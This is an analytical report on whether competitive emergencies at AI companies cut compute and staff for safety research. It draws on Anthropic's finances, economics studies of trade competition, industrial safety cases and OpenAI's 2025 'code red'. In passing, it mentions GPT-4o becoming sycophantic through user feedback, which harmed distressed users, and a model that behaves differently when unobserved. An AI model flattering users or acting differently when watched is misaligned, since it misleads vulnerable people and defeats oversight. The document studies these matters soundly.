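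But a large budget leaves no slack if every chip already has a use. Anthropic's accounts suggest that its chips did, because it paid extra for more compute, which a company with idle chips would have little reason to do. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that revenue rose by about 47% between the second and third quarters, to $17 billion. The compute bill rose by about three-quarters, from the $5.6 billion given in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). The company made a third-quarter operating loss of $567 million, which it attributed mainly to compute bought under short-term commitments, which "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year deals. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts spending on this short-term compute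 at $5 billion, or about half of the quarter's compute bill.

Yet Anthropic had a great deal of financial slack, even though it apparently had very little spare compute. Nolan reports that it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, although Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile for investors, lists $69.8 billion in purchase commitments and leases due over the following 12 months.

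The short-term purchases show that a company can buy more chips when it has to, so a rich company might get through a "code red" without taking compute from its researchers. But it can't count on this. Anthropic's prospectus, which Forlini quotes, warns that Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply its compute while competing with it, and could "prioritize their own compute needs". Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the largest cloud companies would invest nearly $700 billion that year and that the industry still wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand. If several AI companies face an emergency in the same month, they will bid for the same chips, and any company that is outbid will have to reallocate compute it already has.

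### What research gets

Epoch AI has compiled rough figures on how Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, divide compute between research and customers. Epoch AI calls the Anthropic estimate somewhat speculative because it relies on press reports of the company's finances. The last column below shows research as a share of the two amounts combined.

| Company and period | R&D compute | Compute for customers | R&D share |
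|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

A company can devote a high share of its compute to research without having spare capacity. Z.ai earned only $27 million in that half year, so it had few customers to serve, and it spent almost seven times its revenue on R&D compute.

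*Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on R&D and less than a third on serving customers. R&D therefore took more than $4.45 billion, more than Anthropic spent on research compute in all of 2025, so customers did not crowd out research. The share going to customers also seems to have fallen from about 40%, although the two estimates use different methods.

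If safety research received the 6% of research compute that Gan reports, it would have used at least $267 million of compute in that half year, well over half of Anthropic's total compute spending in 2023. This estimate is weak because the 6% came from a single week and may not apply to everything the company counts as R&D. But it suggests that fast growth can protect the absolute amount of compute safety research gets, even when chips are scarce.

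Growth also brings new uses for chips inside the research department. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents (AI systems that write and run software), valued at the prices customers pay, was recently doubling about every month. These agents may speed up safety research too, but they use compute that could have gone to other experiments. A safety team can therefore be refused compute even while the research budget is growing quickly, unless the company has reserved some for it in advance.

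A crisis that begins with lost customers could work differently. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, while its huge compute commitments would put pressure on its margins if demand slowed. If customers left, the chips they had been using would sit idle, and lending them to researchers would cost the company little because it would have to pay for them anyway. Safety researchers might then find compute easier to get while the company was looking for salaries to cut.

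## What happened to research and safety in other industries under pressure?

A company that loses customers may lend its idle resources to researchers or cut research to save money. Economists have tested which happens by studying manufacturing, where Chinese imports took sales from many Western companies in the 1990s and 2000s. The imports affected some industries much more than others, so economists can compare companies that faced a lot of new competition with those that faced little.

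### American manufacturers patented less

Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *Foreign Competition and Domestic Innovation*, matched more than 170,000 US patents to 6,081 companies listed on North American stock exchanges. They measured how much Chinese imports grew in each industry between 1991 and 2007, as a percentage of the American market in 1991. An American industry that was already innovating less might also attract imports, which could make it appear that competition had caused the decline. To avoid this error, they used only the part of import growth that they could predict from Chinese exports to eight other rich countries.

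For each percentage point that imports gained, a company's patents fell by about 1.35% compared with those of less exposed companies. Its R&D spending fell by 0.95% and its worldwide sales by 0.79%. Imports gained 4.5 points on average over each eight-year period, which implies a loss of about 6% of patents.

Patents fell roughly in line with sales, staff and equipment, so the average company did less research mainly because it had shrunk. Weaker companies fared worse. Where a company had less capital per worker than was normal for its industry, each one-point rise in imports reduced its patents by 2.41%, while companies with more capital per worker saw almost no decline. Among companies that began with little capital or low profits, patents also fell faster than sales and employment, so research shrank more than the business did.

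The study also shows that growth in patenting can hide losses from import competition. Imports grew fastest in industries such as computers, where patenting had been rising quickly since before China became a serious competitor. In a comparison that ignores this trend, each point of imports is associated with only 0.32% fewer patents, which could be chance. When Autor and colleagues allowed for the separate trends in computers and chemicals, the figure was 0.91% and clearly not chance. Exploratory safety research at an AI company could likewise grow during a crisis and still be smaller than it would otherwise have been.

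Most of this pressure built up over years. Autor and colleagues used two changes in trade policy, one in 2000 and one that ended in 2005, and again found less patenting in the industries most exposed to them. But they compared eight-year periods, so even these tests can't show what companies did in the first few months.

### Europe's disputed boom

In *Trade Induced Technical Change?*, Bloom, Draca and Van Reenen (2016) found the opposite for twelve European countries between 1996 and 2007. When China's share of an industry's imports rose by ten percentage points, companies in that industry took out 3.2% more patents and spent about 12% more on R&D. The patent result covers 8,480 companies.

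Europe's removal of limits on Chinese textiles and clothing gave researchers a more precisely dated shock to study. China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, and Europe lifted the limits in 2002 and 2005. Imports of the affected products from China rose by 240% on average. The limits had covered 77% of cotton fabric products but only 2% of wool fabric products, so two fairly similar industries received very different shocks. Many people had doubted that Europe would go through with the change, so companies had less reason to prepare for it.

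One explanation Bloom and colleagues discuss is that skilled workers and equipment can become trapped in making old products. When those products stop selling, it costs a company less to put its people to work on something new. By the same reasoning, an AI company would give its idle chips to its researchers.

Jobs fell most in the year the imports arrived, but the effect on patents was largest three years later. Patent counts from the first year would have mainly reflected older projects.

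However, the rise in patents did not hold up when Campbell and Mau (2020) reanalyzed the same data in *On "Trade Induced Technical Change"*. They found a problem with how the original study handled companies with no patents in a given year. Bloom and colleagues used logarithms to measure percentage changes, and zero has no logarithm, so they added one to every patent count. The table compares textile companies that lost protection with those that had no protection to begin with.

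| Average patents per company | 2000 | 2005 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly exposed companies | 0.72 | 0.042 | −94% |
| Other textile companies | 1.97 | 0.11 | −94% |
| Newly exposed, after adding one | 1.72 | 1.042 | −39% |
| Other companies, after adding one | 2.97 | 1.11 | −63% |

Both groups' patents fell by 94%, mostly because the patent office had not finished processing the recent applications. Adding one to each company's patent count made the percentage fall look much smaller for companies that had few patents to begin with, which happened to be the ones facing Chinese competition. Those companies therefore seemed to do better than the others, although both groups' patents had fallen by the same percentage.

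Bloom and colleagues had run one check that should have avoided the problem, but Campbell and Mau found coding errors in it. When they used the true patent counts, the effect of Chinese imports was indistinguishable from zero. When they also corrected the other errors, the effect was negative. Their critique covers only patents, so the European increases in R&D and computer use may still be real. The American decline is the more trustworthy result on patents.

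### Why competition could push either way

Aghion, Bloom and colleagues proposed in *Competition and Innovation* (2005) that innovation first rises with competition and then falls. In their model, a company decides how hard to innovate by comparing its profits before and after a successful innovation.

Suppose two equally advanced companies each earn $10 million, and whichever moves ahead will earn $30 million. The reward for innovating is $20 million. Fiercer competition then makes the two undercut each other, which cuts their profits to $2 million each, but a leader can still earn $28 million. The reward has risen to $26 million, so both companies try harder to move ahead. A company that has already fallen behind earns nothing and can only hope to catch up. Fiercer competition cuts its reward for doing so from $10 million to $2 million, and it may give up.

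The curve bends because competition also changes how many companies are level with their rivals, ahead or behind. Equal rivals have little reason to break away when competition is weak, so companies in many industries stay close together, and a bit more competition pushes them to innovate. When competition is strong, one company soon pulls ahead, and more of the remaining innovation depends on discouraged followers.

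Aghion and colleagues tested this on 311 British companies in 17 industries from 1973 to 1994. They measured competition (*c*) as one minus the average profit margin, so that *c* = 1 means that nobody makes a profit beyond the cost of capital. They measured innovation by patents, and gave more weight to those that later patents cited. Leaving out differences between industries and years, their preferred curve is

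expected patents ∝ exp(387.46*c* − 204.55*c*²)

which peaks at *c* = 387.46 ÷ (2 × 204.55), or about 0.947. That is a profit margin of just over 5%, close to the typical industry in the sample. At a margin of 10%, the curve implies 36% fewer patents than at the peak, and at a margin of zero, 44% fewer. The shape held up when they used privatizations, the European single market and rulings by the British competition authority to isolate changes in competition that innovation had not caused. With R&D spending in place of patents they found the same shape, but in a much smaller sample where it could have been chance.

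Autor and colleagues suggest that this could explain the difference between the American and European findings, since American industries tend to have larger gaps between leaders and followers. If Campbell and Mau are right, that difference is smaller than it appears. The two studies also define pressure differently, as a share of the whole market in America and as a share of imports in Europe, so a ten-point change in one is not equivalent to a ten-point change in the other.

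The leading AI companies often release models of similar quality within months of each other, so they would be among the close rivals that innovate more under pressure. A developer that has fallen far behind would be more likely to give up. But the model is about innovations that earn money. An interpretability result that rivals can read and use adds little to a company's lead, so exploratory safety research could lose out at the companies where competition produces the most innovation.

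### Companies that kept the patents and dropped the science

*The decline of science in corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2018) uses scientific papers to examine whether companies moved from open-ended research to safer projects, which patents can't show. It covers 452,297 articles that employees of 4,608 listed American companies published, alone or with others, between 1980 and 2006.

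Among companies that published any papers, output fell by about 20% per decade, even when each company was compared with its own earlier years. It fell by about 25% per decade at companies that already had a research program in the early 1980s. The number of papers in the most influential quarter of journals fell by about a third, while the number in the least influential quarter hardly changed. Meanwhile, the average number of patents roughly doubled.

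In 1989 IBM began requiring its scientists to earn 25–50% of their performance points through patents, the sort of change in targets that March had in mind. Its scientists published 1,212 papers in 1992 and 602 in 2006, while the company's patents rose from 853 to 3,626.

The 2018 paper discusses competition as a possible cause but doesn't test it. Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi tested it in *Killing the Golden Goose?* (2015), an earlier version with a smaller sample of 1,014 companies. Companies published fewer papers and spent less on R&D where Chinese imports grew faster. After the researchers accounted for imports, no significant downward trend in papers remained. They called this an association. Industries that were running out of scientific opportunities may also have been the ones that attracted imports, and companies began retreating from science well before China joined the World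 Trade Organization.

One study found that patents rose in the industries with more imports, which contradicts the estimate by Autor and colleagues. Theirs deserves more weight because their design better separates cause from coincidence. Both studies found that R&D spending fell.

The 2015 version reports that between 1980 and 2007, R&D spending held steady relative to sales, while papers relative to accumulated R&D fell by 66% of their average value. This may be its most relevant result for AI companies, because it shows that a company can keep its research budget and still do much less science. Some newspapers, similarly, once spent heavily on the internet without trying much that was new.

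The decline was in papers in basic-research journals, which makes secrecy a less likely explanation. Companies that were still doing the research but keeping quiet about it should have held back applied papers first, because those reveal the most to rivals. Impatient shareholders are also a weaker explanation than they seem, because private European companies cut back at about the same rate as listed ones.

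A more hopeful possibility is that companies left basic science to universities and start-ups and bought what they needed. Arora and colleagues found no sign that inventions had come to depend less on science. If others do the work equally well, society may lose little when a company stops. Safety research on unreleased models is harder to replace, because outsiders can't study those models unless the developer gives them access.

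### Accidents when profits are low, or nearly high enough

A factory or airline that is short of money can save some immediately by postponing maintenance or rushing its staff. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. Less profitable airlines had more accidents and more incidents, which are less serious safety events, especially among the smaller airlines. The study concerns ordinary variation in profits rather than emergencies. The correlation also doesn't establish that low profits made airlines less safe, because bad management could cause both problems.

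In a later study, Madsen, a researcher at Brigham Young University, compared the profits of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 with each airline's own target. For every 10% by which an airline missed or exceeded its target, an accident became 7% less likely. Airlines were safest when they were doing much better or much worse than in the recent past. Accidents were most likely when profits were close to the target, where a small saving could decide whether the airline reached it. Madsen doubted that managers consciously traded safety for profit.

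The two airline studies are partly compatible. An airline can make low profits every year and still be exactly on target, which would count as trouble in Rose's data and as the dangerous middle in Madsen's. But they imply different things about a crisis. If an AI company resembles Madsen's airlines, its safety work is at greater risk when the company is nearly level with a rival than when it is far behind.

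Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel found much the same pattern in worker injuries in *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (2017), using the US workplace safety regulator's records from individual sites. Injury and illness rates were higher at companies that met or just beat stock analysts' profit forecasts than at companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. The companies that met or just beat forecasts also had heavier workloads and unusually low discretionary spending. Some companies must have cut corners and missed the forecast anyway. Because they fall in the comparison group, the true effect of chasing a forecast is probably larger than the measured one.

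Quarterly forecasts are also a routine pressure. In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016), Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw studied something closer to a shock. Using several research designs and injury data from individual workplaces, they found that injury rates rose with a company's debt and after unexpected losses of cash, and fell after unexpected gains. The result for gains is more persuasive because bad management might cause both losses and injuries, but it is hard to see why an unexpected windfall would make a workplace safer unless lack of money had been making it dangerous. They also found that a company's market value fell substantially as injuries rose, so saving money on safety was probably bad for shareholders too.

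On this evidence, an AI company as rich as Anthropic has little excuse to cut safety staff in a crisis, even if it can't always buy compute in time.

### The loss of *Columbia*

The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its way back to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had struck the left wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, blamed NASA's organization as well as the foam.

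The shuttle program lost roughly 40% of its purchasing power in the decade before the loss of *Columbia*. NASA had also promised to finish a core section of the International Space Station by February 19, 2004, and managers received a screensaver that counted down to the date. Foam had come loose on earlier flights without disaster, and managers gradually came to treat it as a maintenance problem. While *Columbia* was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing, but managers did not pursue the request.

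The shuttle engineers wanted pictures of the wing because they couldn't tell whether it had a hole in it, but they struggled to justify the effort and expense without the evidence those pictures would have supplied. A researcher who suspects that a new model behaves differently when nobody is watching has the same difficulty. The board recommended a technical authority independent of the shuttle program and its schedule.

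The board's account shows how pressure can stop people from asking a question, but it is only one case, and investigators studied it because it ended in disaster. Other programs with tight budgets and fixed dates have flown safely and did not prompt reports of that length, so the account can't show how often pressure has this effect. NASA also had no competitor about to overtake it.

### Nuclear plants that stayed safe

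Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) is the best evidence that competitive pressure need not harm safety. When many American states opened their electricity markets, utilities with regulated prices sold about half of the country's commercial nuclear reactors to independent companies. A regulated utility could generally recover its costs from customers, but the new owners had to cover theirs with what they earned in the market. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety.

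Hausman compared changes in safety at reactors that were sold with changes over the same years at reactors that were not, which removes industry-wide trends. The measures included fires, unplanned shutdowns and workers' exposure to radiation. Safety did not get worse after the sales, and on some measures it improved.

One likely reason is that a reactor makes money only while it runs. Failures that endanger it also tend to shut it down, and under the new rules the owner bore the loss. The federal regulator also stationed inspectors at every plant, whoever owned it. The new owners had chosen to buy, had time to plan, and often ran several reactors already, so the sales were hardly emergencies. Catastrophes are too rare for the study to rule out a change in their likelihood.

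### How far AI companies resemble these

None of these studies measures exploratory safety research, or any other work that shares both its purpose and its long time horizon. The table sorts them by the pressure they examined and by the type of work at an AI company that most resembles what they measured.

| Source | Pressure | Sudden or steady | Nearest work at an AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autor and colleagues | Imports | Mostly steady, with two dated policy changes | Research in general |
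| Bloom and colleagues | Imports | Steady, and sudden for textiles | Research in general |
| Aghion and colleagues | Lower profit margins | Steady, with dated reforms | Capability research |
| Arora and colleagues | Several possible causes | Steady | Exploratory research of all kinds |
| Rose | Low profits | Steady | Applied safety work |
| Madsen at BYU | Distance from a profit target | Steady | Applied safety work |
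| Caskey and Ozel | Profit forecasts | Recurring | Applied safety work |
| Cohn and Wardlaw | Debt and changes in cash | Both | Applied safety work |
| *Columbia* board | Budget and deadline | Both | Applied work, and open questions that arise from it |
| Hausman | Sale into a competitive market | One dated change, then steady | Applied safety work |

The corporate scientists in Arora and colleagues' data are the closest match for exploratory safety researchers, because both do slow, uncertain work. But companies funded chemistry and physics in the hope of new products, whereas much of the benefit from safety research goes to the public and to rivals. A company that won't wait for a profitable discovery has even less reason to wait for one that mainly protects other people, so the decline of corporate science probably understates the risk to safety research.

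Closing a large industrial laboratory saves a lot of money, but an AI company has less financial reason to close its exploratory safety projects because doing so would free very little compute.

Factory and airline safety work shares the purpose of AI safety research, but neglecting it has consequences much sooner. If a plant postpones repairs, someone may get hurt that month, and the company then faces a regulator, an insurer and a frightened workforce. Closing an interpretability project at an AI company has no such immediate effect. Hausman's reassuring result is therefore most relevant to applied safety work, since a model that misbehaves in public drives customers away from its developer, much as a broken reactor reduces its owner's sales. It provides little evidence about research whose absence nobody would notice for years.

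Most of the manufacturers that cut research were losing sales, while the frontier AI companies have been growing at a rate few manufacturers have ever matched. If the American pattern carries over, cuts to research should appear first at developers that are behind and short of capital, and a leader under temporary threat might show no effect. But growth doesn't remove the pressure to shift research towards quick results. IBM, for example, published less while it was patenting more than ever.

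The biggest mismatch between this evidence and crises at AI companies is the timescale. The patent studies compare changes over five or eight years, and the decline in corporate science took 25 years, while a "code red" may last a few weeks. A two-month pause in open-ended research would probably not have shown up in these studies, even if every manufacturer in them had paused.

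## What did OpenAI cut back after its December 2025 "code red"?

OpenAI's December 2025 "code red", which it planned to end after eight weeks, is the best-documented emergency of its kind at an AI company. Journalists obtained details of the memo that started it, executives discussed it in public, and current and former employees later described how the company was dividing its compute. Nearly all of this evidence concerns products and capability research rather than safety.

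### From "code orange" to "code red"

OpenAI declared the code red after about two months of growing concern. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the company wanted 5% more daily users by the end of the year. ChatGPT's usage had been flat since the summer, and the company was then only at "code orange", according to the newsletter Platformer. In mid-November Google released Gemini 3, which beat OpenAI's best model on several benchmarks. Google's Gemini app already had 650 million monthly users, up from 450 million in July.

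OpenAI was not close to collapse. Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford (2025) point out in *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* that ChatGPT still had more than 800 million weekly users. But they also report rumors that many of OpenAI's large pre-training runs in 2025 had produced models no better than earlier ones. Pre-training is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns to predict text from enormous amounts of data. Google credited pre-training with part of Gemini 3's progress, so if the rumors were right, OpenAI's leaders faced a rival whose success they couldn't reproduce. That is close to the loss of control that George and colleagues expect to cause rigidity.

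At first, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended long-term research. In a November memo he warned of "temporary economic headwinds" but called it "critically important" for most of the research team to stay focused on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The Decoder, an AI news site, reports that he would accept falling "temporarily behind in the current regime" to make "very ambitious bets".

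The second memo, on December 1, declared the code red. Google had declared its own over ChatGPT three years earlier, according to Goldman's *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges* (2025). Altman called for a "surge" to improve the chatbot, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CEO Urges 'Code Red' ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). He wanted it to be faster, more reliable, more personal and able to answer a wider range of questions. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that he also encouraged temporary transfers between teams and set up daily calls for the people responsible for the improvements. The calls may have moved decisions up to senior managers, as threat rigidity predicts, or may just have been a quick way to share information.

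### What Altman postponed

According to The Wall Street Journal's report on the "code red" memo, which *OpenAI's 'code red' forces slowdown in health AI agents* (Becker's Hospital Review) summarizes, Altman put off work on advertising, on the personal assistant Pulse, and on agents that would help users with shopping and health. The Associated Press (2025) repeats the list. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) adds that Altman wanted to pause side projects such as Sora, a video generator, for eight weeks.

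None of these accounts includes safety research among the delayed work, but it could have been affected anyway. Journalists summarizing a memo would tend to mention products their readers knew, and a five-person research project could lose two members to a temporary transfer without appearing on any list. Still, the reported delays are evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that leaders under threat single out safety research for cuts.

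Kahn and colleagues report that OpenAI had been counting on advertising and shopping to help it break even by 2030. By delaying both, Altman put off expected income to improve the main product. This is also evidence against the idea that companies in crisis chase quick money.

One instruction was relevant to safety. Altman told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", which include one-click feedback from users. Schechner and colleagues report that relying more on this feedback had earlier helped make the model 4o sycophantic, or too eager to please, and that critics accused it of worsening some users' severe mental-health problems. Altman thought the company had dealt with the worst of this. If he was wrong, the code red would have created more applied safety work, and OpenAI might have asked its exploratory researchers to do it, though none of the accounts describes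 this.

### An ordinary way to focus

At a conference on December 9, Brad Lightcap, then OpenAI's chief operating officer, described code reds as a standard practice that many businesses use to sharpen their focus. "We will come out of it," he said (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap says 'code red' will force the company to focus*). Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said OpenAI had declared several before (Bloomberg Law, 2025, *OpenAI Has Declared 'Code Red' Multiple Times, Executive Says*). Kahn and colleagues mention earlier ones over Anthropic's Claude and the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

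Executives have an obvious reason to play down an emergency. But if Lightcap and Chen are right, December 1 is a poor date for an event study, which compares a measure before and after a shock, because the "before" period would contain earlier code reds. The code red's effects are also hard to date. OpenAI released its GPT-5.2 model in mid-December, but Fidji Simo, its chief of applications, said that it had been in development for months, though the extra resources had helped the launch.

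### Who got compute for research

The main evidence that research suffered is a February 2026 Financial Times report, which The Irish Times also ran as *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*. Ten current and former employees said that OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to the large language models behind ChatGPT. Researchers at OpenAI apply to top executives for computing "credits". Several people said that in recent months executives had often refused researchers who did not work on language models, or had granted them too little compute to validate their research. The teams behind Sora and the image generator DALL-E felt neglected. One person said that OpenAI had also wound down other projects unrelated to language models over the past year.

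The small grants would be especially hard to detect from outside, because the number of projects wouldn't change. If a team needs 100 units of compute to find out whether a method works and executives give it 30, the project continues and the company still pays the team, but the team can't answer its question.

Chen rejected the account. He said that "long-term, foundational research" remained central to OpenAI and still received most of its compute and investment, with "hundreds of bottom-up projects" on questions beyond any single product. He argued that using research in products strengthened the science because researchers got feedback faster. He also said OpenAI had never been more confident in its long-term plan to build an automated researcher. On this view, concentrating on language models is part of a long-term strategy.

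An interview with Chen released on the day of the code-red memo gives his account some support. In *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), an episode of the Core Memory podcast, he discussed ranking about 300 research projects in a lab of 500 people. That is fewer than two people per project if each person works on only one, which suggests that the lab had not put everyone on one model. However, the interview describes the company before the code red.

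Chen could see how all the compute was allocated, while most of the ten employees presumably could not. The ten were also a small, self-selected group at a company that then had about 3,200 staff, and researchers whose projects lost out may resent it. But Chen had reason to reassure recruits and investors, and neither side gave figures that an outsider could check. His statement is also hard to take literally. Epoch AI estimates that all research and development used only about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, so long-term research would have needed practically all of that half to take most of the total, unless the split had changed by February. Chen is more believable if he meant most of the compute reserved for research.

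He and the employees could both be right. Suppose long-term research gets 60 units of compute, split evenly between language models and everything else. If executives then move 25 units to language models, long-term research still gets 60, but researchers in other fields have 5 units instead of 30.

It isn't clear whether safety researchers gained or lost from the shift. Many of them study language models, so some may have gained. But one person familiar with OpenAI's research said that getting resources was "increasingly political" for anyone outside the central teams, which could include safety researchers who study language models.

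The timing of the changes is a bigger problem for the claim about crises. Employees described changes over "recent months" and "the past year", so at least some of the shift came before the code red. The shift looks more like the gradual drift that March described than a response to one memo.

### Three departures, one of them from safety

The Financial Times linked the shift to three departures.

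| | Work at OpenAI | Left | Reasons reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom Cunningham | Economic research | September 2025 | Difficulty publishing good research |
| Andrea Vallone | Safety, especially users in distress | End of 2025 | An "impossible" assignment |
| Jerry Tworek | Reasoning models | January 2026 | Too few resources, and a scientific dispute |

Vallone was the only one who worked on safety. She founded the "Model Policy" research team and led research on how models should respond to users who show signs of emotional dependence or mental-health problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. Her questions were open-ended, but most of this work was probably applied, because it concerned a chatbot already in use. Two people familiar with her exit told the Financial Times that OpenAI had given her an "impossible" mission to protect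 the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT. The code red can't have caused her decision to leave, because Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Having a Mental Health Crisis* had already reported it in November.

She went to Anthropic, so the AI safety field did not lose her. Around the time of the Financial Times report, OpenAI recruited a safety veteran named Scandinaro from Anthropic, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Recruits Anthropic AI Safety Veteran Amid Senior Staff Departures*. Neither move shows how much exploratory safety research OpenAI was doing.

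Cunningham also left before the code red, but he complained about publication rather than compute. He wrote in a parting message that his team faced a tension between doing rigorous analysis and serving as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI. beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*, which carries Wired's reporting, says the apparent retreat from open publication contributed to at least one other departure from the team. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied internally that OpenAI had to act as a responsible leader. The dispute is relevant to safety researchers because they also need permission to publish, but it isn't evidence that their projects shrank.

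Tworek's case is the strongest evidence of pressure on exploratory research, though he worked on capabilities rather than safety. He had helped build o1 and o3, OpenAI's early reasoning models, and wanted to work on continual learning, which would let a model keep learning from new data without losing what it already knew. He argues in The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes* that current models have no good way to update their knowledge when they fail. People close to him told the Financial Times that OpenAI's leaders rejected his requests for more compute and staff, and that the dispute ended in a stand-off with Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist.

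Pachocki may have turned down Tworek's project because he thought Tworek was wrong. People familiar with the dispute said he disagreed with Tworek's specific approach and considered OpenAI's existing language-model architecture more promising. A chief scientist is supposed to turn down projects that look unlikely to work, and Pachocki might have rejected this one even without pressure from competitors. It would help to know whether he had rejected similar proposals before Gemini 3 came out and whether he approved equally unusual ones afterwards. Competition could also have influenced his scientific judgment, since unproven ideas look less attractive to someone who needs a better model soon.

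The Decoder reports that, besides competition, Tworek blames rigid organization charts, which make it hard for teams to do research together, and salaries so high that researchers avoid risks that might lose them their jobs. Both would discourage exploration even without a code red.

### "Side quests" and the end of Sora

OpenAI kept cutting back after the planned eight weeks. In March 2026 Simo told staff, "We cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests," as Quartz reports. Altman and Chen were choosing lower-priority work to drop so that OpenAI could concentrate on coding tools and business customers. Executives called Anthropic's rise a "wake-up call". In December the priority had been improving ChatGPT, so a research team that had won support by promising to help the chatbot might have needed a new argument by March.

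There was a case for cutting back, because current and former employees said OpenAI had lost much of its focus in 2025, according to Futurism's *Code Crimson*. If so, OpenAI may have been on the side of Nohria and Gulati's curve where a cut helps.

On March 24 OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that the company wanted to narrow its focus and use of resources, and that the app was consuming a lot of compute. Field's *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator* (2026) reports that OpenAI also dropped a $1 billion deal with Disney and its plans for video generation in ChatGPT. It had announced the Disney deal in December, during the code red. OpenAI repaired ChatGPT first and made deeper cuts elsewhere later, which fits problemistic search.

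Although OpenAI closed the app, it told Engadget that the Sora research team would continue to work on simulating the physical world, to help develop robots (*OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*, 2026). That work is further from a finished product than a video app is. If OpenAI kept its word, it gave up a product and kept an exploratory team, the opposite of what the squeeze claim predicts.

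### Rivals or investors?

OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it another reason to close Sora. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) argues that, ahead of a possible listing, OpenAI's unprofitable products that used a lot of energy were bound to be cut first. Calcalist's *Code red* attributes the March change of strategy to Anthropic's success with business customers and OpenAI's struggle to find a business model that could justify its costs.

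Competition explains the December decisions better than a desire to impress investors does. A company mainly trying to impress investors would have wanted advertising revenue as soon as possible, but Altman postponed advertising. Both motives fit the closure of Sora, which used scarce chips and lost money, and there is no good way to tell how much each contributed.

The listing had a more direct influence later. OpenAI filed for it confidentially in June 2026, according to Ghosts in the Machine's *OpenAI Stalls at $50BN, a Fifth Below Its Own Target* (2026). By December 2026 its annualized revenue had been flat since September, and executives were telling staff to treat revenue as their "North Star", as Yildirim (2026) reports in *OpenAI Has a New North Star, and It's Not More Users*. Altman had by then postponed the listing until 2027, saying OpenAI wanted to handle rising safety concerns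 as a private company. Shareholder pressure would have no planned end, unlike a code red, and Altman evidently thought it could make some safety decisions harder.

### How much of the claim holds up

Google's advance and Altman's alarm, the first two steps in the claim, are both well documented. OpenAI also narrowed its focus, at least among its products. It is less clear that control narrowed too, because the Financial Times describes it as normal at large technology companies for researchers to apply to top executives for compute, and doesn't report when OpenAI adopted the practice.

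OpenAI certainly moved resources between products. Based on the employees' account, some exploratory research probably lost compute as well, but the code red may have had little to do with it. ThePrint reports that Altman said in August 2026 that OpenAI had fallen behind where it wanted to be "specifically on pretraining in research". If that weakness let Google catch up, some of the problems in OpenAI's research came before the code red and helped cause it.

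The case does not test the last link, that exploratory safety research lost more than other work. OpenAI may have the records to test it, since its executives decide on requests for compute. Suppose they approved 60% of requests from both safety researchers and other long-term researchers in the six months before December 1. If they approved 40% from each group in the following six months, both groups lost equally. If they approved 20% from safety researchers and 40% from the others, safety research lost more. The amounts granted would matter too, because an approval for 30 units is little use to a team that needs 100.

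## Does breaking up a safety team mean less safety research?

Outsiders can't see how OpenAI's executives decide on requests for compute, but they can see the company reorganize its safety teams. It did so five times between May 2024 and August 2026, counting one disputed case. Critics treat each change as a cut, while OpenAI says it is bringing safety work closer to model development. A dissolved team is weak evidence for either view, because the same people may continue the same work under another manager. The best evidence of a loss concerns Superalignment, the first team OpenAI dissolved. But its compute shortage began before the breakup, and a dispute inside the company may have contributed to it as much as competition with rivals did.

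| Date | What changed | Nearest competitive pressure | OpenAI's stated reason | Staff and compute afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Superalignment dissolved | No specific rival named; OpenAI launched GPT-4o that week | Spreading its members across research would serve its goals better | About 25 people reassigned; compute unknown |
| October 2024 | AGI Readiness dissolved | No specific rival named | Unclear | Members offered other jobs, and some left; compute unknown |
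| February 2026 | Mission Alignment disbanded | Code red of December 2025 | Unclear | Seven people moved to other teams; compute unknown |
| July 2026 | Safety and research merged under one vice president | Anthropic's strength with business customers | Faster training and releases made safety harder to coordinate | Head of safety systems left; compute unknown |
| End of July 2026 (disputed) | Preparedness reportedly disbanded | Same rivalry, before a planned share sale | Denies disbanding the team | Its head changed jobs; no known layoffs; compute unknown |

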